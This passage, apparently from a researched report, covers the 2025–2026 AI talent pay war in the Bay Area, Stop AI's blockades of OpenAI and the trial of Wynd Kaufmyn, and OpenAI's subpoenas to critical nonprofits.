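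Meta, the owner of Facebook, then offered researchers much higher pay. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a laboratory to build "superintelligence", meaning AI more capable than people. He chose Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to run it with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic days after hiring Friedman. Meta has its headquarters in Menlo Park, south of San Francisco, so researchers at labs in the city could join it without leaving the Bay Area.

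Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), carrying a Washington Post story, compared that with the $17.1 million median pay of chief executives at S&P companies in 2024. His claim is weak evidence of what anyone received, because he was describing a rival's offers and had an interest in presenting Meta as a company that could attract people only with money.

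After several researchers left OpenAI for Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said that the company's leaders were talking around the clock to people with offers, adjusting pay and looking for "creative ways to recognize and reward top talent", according to TechSpot. Altman said that none of OpenAI's top talent had accepted Meta's offers. Whether that was accurate depends on whom he counted as top talent and when he said it.

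The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher in Seattle, turned down a first offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years, met Zuckerberg, and accepted a second offer of about $250 million. Wired reported that Meta had offered some people as much as $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Meta spokesman Andy Stone said such claims were false.

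Many of these numbers are hard to compare because some cover one year and others cover four, and some are offers rather than actual pay.

| | Reported amount | Average per year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical top AI engineers | $3–7 million a year | $3–7 million | Paid |
| Google DeepMind, top researchers | $20 million a year | $20 million | Offered |
| Meta, signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | $100 million | One-off | Offered, according to Altman |
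| Meta, Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years | $62.5 million | Accepted |
| Meta, largest packages | Up to $300 million over four years | Up to $75 million | Disputed by Meta |

The Financial Times reported the typical range in the table and said some top engineers earned more than $10 million a year. Deitke's package was worth $62.5 million a year, 9 to 21 times the typical range. An ordinary software engineer at an AI startup would have earned less than the bottom of that range.

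A $250 million pay package usually consists largely of company shares, which employees receive in stages, so its final value depends on the share price and on how long they stay. Meta's shares trade publicly, and its staff can sell them once they own them outright. OpenAI is still private, and its employees can generally sell only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI's offer could therefore be worth more on paper than a rival's but be harder to turn into cash.

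Some researchers refused large offers. The most extreme figure comes from the *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026*, published by the recruiting company HeroHunt, which says a researcher rejected $1.5 billion from Zuckerberg because he valued his scientific independence. The Wall Street Journal had identified the researcher as Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the San Francisco startup Thinking Machines Lab. It said the package could have been worth that much over at least six years if he earned top bonuses and Meta's share price rose exceptionally. Meta called the description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025, so his case is poor evidence that money could no longer attract researchers.

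Reliable figures for 2026 are scarcer. The best guide to pay beyond the star researchers is a Wall Street Journal report from the end of 2025, which put OpenAI's average stock compensation at about $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. Compensation varies widely between staff, but the average matters more to San Francisco than Deitke's package because thousands of well-paid employees might push up rents across the city, which a handful of very rich researchers could not do.

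### Twelve-hour days, six days a week

Many startups offered shares that might one day be valuable in return for long hours. Nolan (2025) reported in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed...* that in mid-2025 some Bay Area AI startups were asking staff to work "996", from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. This schedule totals 72 hours, almost twice a standard working week. A few months earlier, Artisan had advertised its software as a worker that would not complain about such conditions.

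Fortune (2025) reports that Martin Mignot, a partner at the venture firm Index Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that the Standard's owner, Michael Moritz, "introduced the West" to 996 in a 2018 piece that was controversial at the time. Mignot added that the schedule had "quietly become the norm across tech". He invests in startups and was praising their intensity, so his word alone does not establish how common the schedule was.

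Spending data offers some independent support. Quartz reported that Ramp, a payments company, found businesses were using their company cards more on Saturdays in 2025 than in earlier years, with much of the increase going to restaurants and delivery services. That suggests more people were working on Saturdays. The data doesn't show whether their employers required it or how many hours they worked, since a team that ordered lunch one Saturday a month would also add to the total.

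In July 2026, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a network for software startups, was still arguing that successful startups work in the office six days a week, according to Fortune (2026). He mocked people who would settle for an expensive watch when he thought a startup could make them far richer.

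## What did Stop AI do at OpenAI's offices, and how did OpenAI treat its critics?

Stop AI, a small activist group based in Oakland, wanted OpenAI to stop its work altogether. From September 2024 to February 2025, its members repeatedly blocked the company's doors or the road outside, and in August 2026 one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail for it. Other critics of OpenAI kept to lobbying and open letters. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers sent several of them subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The Standard reported on the subpoenas that September.

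### The case for a permanent ban

Sam Kirchner, a former electrical technician, and Guido Reichstadter, a jeweller with a degree in physics and maths, founded Stop AI in 2024. The group wants OpenAI shut down and AGI permanently banned by the government, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. It had four full-time members and about 15 volunteers, according to a count by The Register cited in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

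Kirchner told KQED in February 2025 that nobody can prove that something smarter than people will stay safe forever. He said it might come to want something that leads to human extinction, much as humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Members often cite the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20 per cent. Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, said in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years.

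Kirchner's argument supports caution better than it supports Kaufmyn's timetable, because the lack of a proof of permanent safety does not show how likely a disaster is or when it might come. Stop AI has also been wrong about where the danger starts. Its first website warned of doom from any model trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, a claim it later dropped. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, pointed out in the Techdirt article that companies have since trained dozens of models with over 100 times that much computation.

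Pause AI is a different organization, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023 to seek a halt to "dangerous frontier AI". It rejects breaking the law. Kirchner and Reichstadter had both been involved, but Holly Elmore, who runs its separate US group from Berkeley, said she "kicked them out" because they wanted illegal civil disobedience, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

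### The blockades

Stop AI members blocked the road in front of OpenAI on 12 September 2024 and the entrance on 24 September and 21 October, according to Techdirt. Kirchner and Reichstadter already faced charges over those protests when the group returned to OpenAI's Mission Bay headquarters on 22 February 2025.

It was a Saturday and the offices were closed. Reichstadter told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. He, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of the door, and OpenAI called 911. According to the trial evidence described in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet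 to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cut the chain.

Fox LA, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests for trespassing. Techdirt identified the people in the police van as Reichstadter, Jacob Freeman and Derek Allen. KQED also listed Kaufmyn among those detained, and the district attorney said she received a citation, so police may have cited her without taking her away.

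Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanours. The three admitted blocking the doors and told KQED they were going to court to publicize their cause. Techdirt reports that trials of Stop AI members began in January and October 2025, but KQED reported that the defendants were still awaiting trial that December. The earlier dates were probably hearings or planned trial dates.

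### A subpoena on stage

The defendants wanted a jury to hear from Sam Altman, who had co-chaired Lurie's transition team. On 3 November 2025, Altman had just sat down for a public conversation with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when a man left his second-row seat, climbed onto the stage and said he had a subpoena. The host, Manny Yekutiel, took the paper and passed it to security, and the audience booed.

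The man was an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. The office said its staff had already tried to reach Altman at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal (Simon and Council, 2025, *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr*). In California, refusing to take a subpoena does not invalidate its delivery.

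Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* prematurely reported that Altman would have to appear as a witness. His lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge, and the court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn hoped to issue it again, but there is no sign that Altman ever testified.

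### The lockdown and the split

Kirchner missed the hearing on 21 November, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. Shortly before 11 a.m. that day, police received a 911 call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside, as Wired reported in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. According to an internal message, a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The company also told staff to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo.

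Stop AI named Kirchner the next day. It said that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The member feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group said it had expelled him, told the police and warned the major AI companies. Kirchner posted that he was no longer associated with Stop AI. He was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman.

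No court appears to have ruled on the alleged assault or threats, and the arrest warrant was for the missed hearing in the trespassing case. Callers to the police said Kirchner had threatened to "murder people". An OpenAI security official told staff during the lockdown that there was no sign of "active threat activity", and Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. The group's concern still deserves weight, because it was reporting its own co-founder and had nothing obvious to gain from the publicity.

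The group's commitment to nonviolence had also been strained before then. In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many of those developers "would have a bullet put through their head". Weiss-Blatt argues that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize vulnerable followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Fortune that it would be wrong to blame violence on such groups merely for existing. Kirchner's case partly supports both views. He had said publicly that a criminal record did not matter if everyone was about to die, but the other members went to the police when he allegedly gave up nonviolence.

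After a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home on 10 April 2026, Pause AI and Stop AI condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member.

Stop AI said that month that it had removed both founders in 2025. Reichstadter seems to have broken with the group less completely than Kirchner, since he spoke beside its members when Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026 and Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated. In autumn 2025 he held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic to demand a meeting with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not respond. On 4 December police arrested him outside OpenAI for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away, and he was still in county jail without bond the next day.

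### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. California's standard jury instruction on necessity, known as CALCRIM 3403, requires a defendant to prove that six things are more likely true than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
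2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid.
4. She actually believed that her acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed it too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Kaufmyn's sincerity was in little doubt. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, and his standing could help show that her fear was reasonable. The first two elements were much harder to meet. The defence usually covers immediate emergencies, whereas this danger might arrive in one to three years. It is also hard to see how chaining a closed office on a Saturday was necessary to prevent extinction, and the protesters could have lobbied, campaigned or moved to the sidewalk instead.

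Neither Gazetteer SF nor the district attorney reported whether Judge Michael Begert let the jury consider the necessity defence. Begert allowed Russell, an AI expert, to testify, but he could still have refused to instruct the jury on it. If he refused, the jury never decided whether the blockade was justified. Either way, the verdict does not settle whether AGI threatens humanity.

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Begert then dismissed one count "because of first amendment issues", Mishaan said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

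| Count | Penal Code section | Jury's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) | Guilty | Judge dismissed it |
| Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business | 602(k) | Guilty | Conviction stood |
| Unlawful assembly | 407 | Guilty | Conviction stood |
| Refusing to disperse | 409 | Guilty | Conviction stood |

The district attorney's office described the last count as a refusal to disperse "at a riot", which makes the protest sound more violent than it was. Section 409 also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning.

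Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". In its account, her office did not identify anyone the blockade put at risk or mention that a chained door could be dangerous in a fire. The case for trespass was stronger, because police had offered the protesters a legal place to continue a few feet away.

Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and was sentenced to 14 days. She expected to serve seven, because each day served earned two days of credit. She also had to pay fines and fees or work them off with 128 hours of community service. The court ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which Mishaan planned to challenge.

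### Three newsrooms on Stop AI

The Standard's known stories about the group focus on people in dramatic circumstances. The headline of its December 2025 report on Kirchner referred to a "'volatile' activist whose death threats shut down OpenAI office". This presents the threats as fact, but the article attributes that claim to callers. *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*, Emily Shugerman's August 2026 profile of Kaufmyn, describes her altering an old pair of jeans and preparing for a birthday dinner on the eve of her surrender.

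KQED gave more space to the charges, the court dates and the defendants' reasons for breaking the law. Gazetteer SF followed the trial and was more sceptical about the group's reach. It noted that Stop AI had "struggled to gain traction" and that Gazetteer's reporter was the only journalist to answer the emailed invitation to the press conference before the trial.

The Guardian's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message for OpenAI* reported a belief that Kaufmyn was the first person jailed for protesting AI, but Reichstadter had been in jail eight months before her. Kaufmyn may well be the first to serve a jail sentence after a conviction.

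### Subpoenas to the nonprofits

Shugerman's September 2025 story covered critics who had not blocked OpenAI's doors, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. In August, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home in Washington, DC, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He remembered thinking, "Wow, they're really doing this," according to Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*.

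The subpoena came out of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, filed against the company in 2024. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission by moving towards a for-profit structure. Encode, which was not a party to the case, had filed an amicus brief supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI suspected that Musk or other rivals were funding its critics. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that an OpenAI representative, on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, suggested that they were "funded by our competitors".

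Some of the evidence for this suspicion was flimsy. OpenAI saw a possible link to Musk because the chair of one group, CANI, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house told the Standard they had named the company after the street's old name, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The suspicion was more reasonable for the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, because Musk had given it $10 million in 2015.

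The Standard described requests for documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and for any communications with him or Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid for OpenAI. Calvin said no such documents existed. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the demands, which went further than those the Standard described. The blogger thezvi, a strong critic of the company's conduct, transcribed all nine in *OpenAI #15*. They covered Encode's funding sources and all its documents on OpenAI's governance and on SB 53, whether or not Musk was involved.

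SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, requires certain developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report serious safety incidents to the state and share their assessments of catastrophic risks. Encode had worked on the bill, and the legislature was still debating it when the subpoena arrived. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the end of September. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Calvin said he had waited until then to speak about the SB 53 request so that a fight with OpenAI would not distract from the bill. That explains why the Standard's story did not mention the request, which was the most damaging detail.

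The Standard had found at least two other groups that had received similar demands. By mid-October the number was at least seven, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the San Francisco Foundation, a local philanthropy that had argued OpenAI's assets belonged to a charitable purpose. Others included Ekō and the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, received a subpoena at his home in Oklahoma.

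OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told the Standard the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step after Encode chose to support Musk in court. He said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that the process server phoned Calvin in advance. Calvin had told the Standard about several days of strange calls, so the two accounts of the delivery may be compatible.

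Kwon's defence is stronger for the questions about Musk than for the others. A company may reasonably ask whether the person suing it is paying for a supporting brief. But Michael Page, a lawyer and former OpenAI employee, said that the Midas Project, Ekō and a third recipient had filed no brief in the case. He argued that the link between them and Encode was their campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring. Page had worked with several of the groups, but the requests' wording supports his complaint that they were too broad.

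Kwon also said that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53. But the company had written to Newsom's office asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. OpenAI called this harmonization. Calvin said it could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote of the affair that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

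None of this proves that OpenAI set out to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that its outside lawyers may have drafted the requests aggressively without much supervision. The burden on a small organization was much the same either way. Calvin told the Standard that if the goal was to make Encode's work harder, he could not say "it didn't have any success".

Encode objected and gave OpenAI no documents, and Calvin said the company never replied. Kwon said in October that the evidence-gathering stage was over. On 18 May 2026 a judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The ruling did not address the nonprofits' funding. Musk said he would appeal.

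### Protest in 2026

The largest marches of 2026 were much bigger than Stop AI's own events, which drew about 20 people. In March, nearly 200 people marched between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). Stop AI took part, although the marchers made a milder demand than its own, asking each company to pause if all the other leading labs did too. In July, "hundreds" walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hunter's *Photos* (2026).

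Turnout did not grow steadily after that. Only about two dozen people came to a rally outside Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Some protesters elsewhere took greater risks. In August, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office who had occupied it for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

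Stop AI began to put more effort into seeking support at City Hall. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said that legislators were the ones who "need to stop those companies" and that she hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from City College. Others returned to Reichstadter's earlier tactic, the hunger strike. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Pho found that many AI safety advocates were still reluctant to take drastic measures, despite their warnings of an apocalypse.
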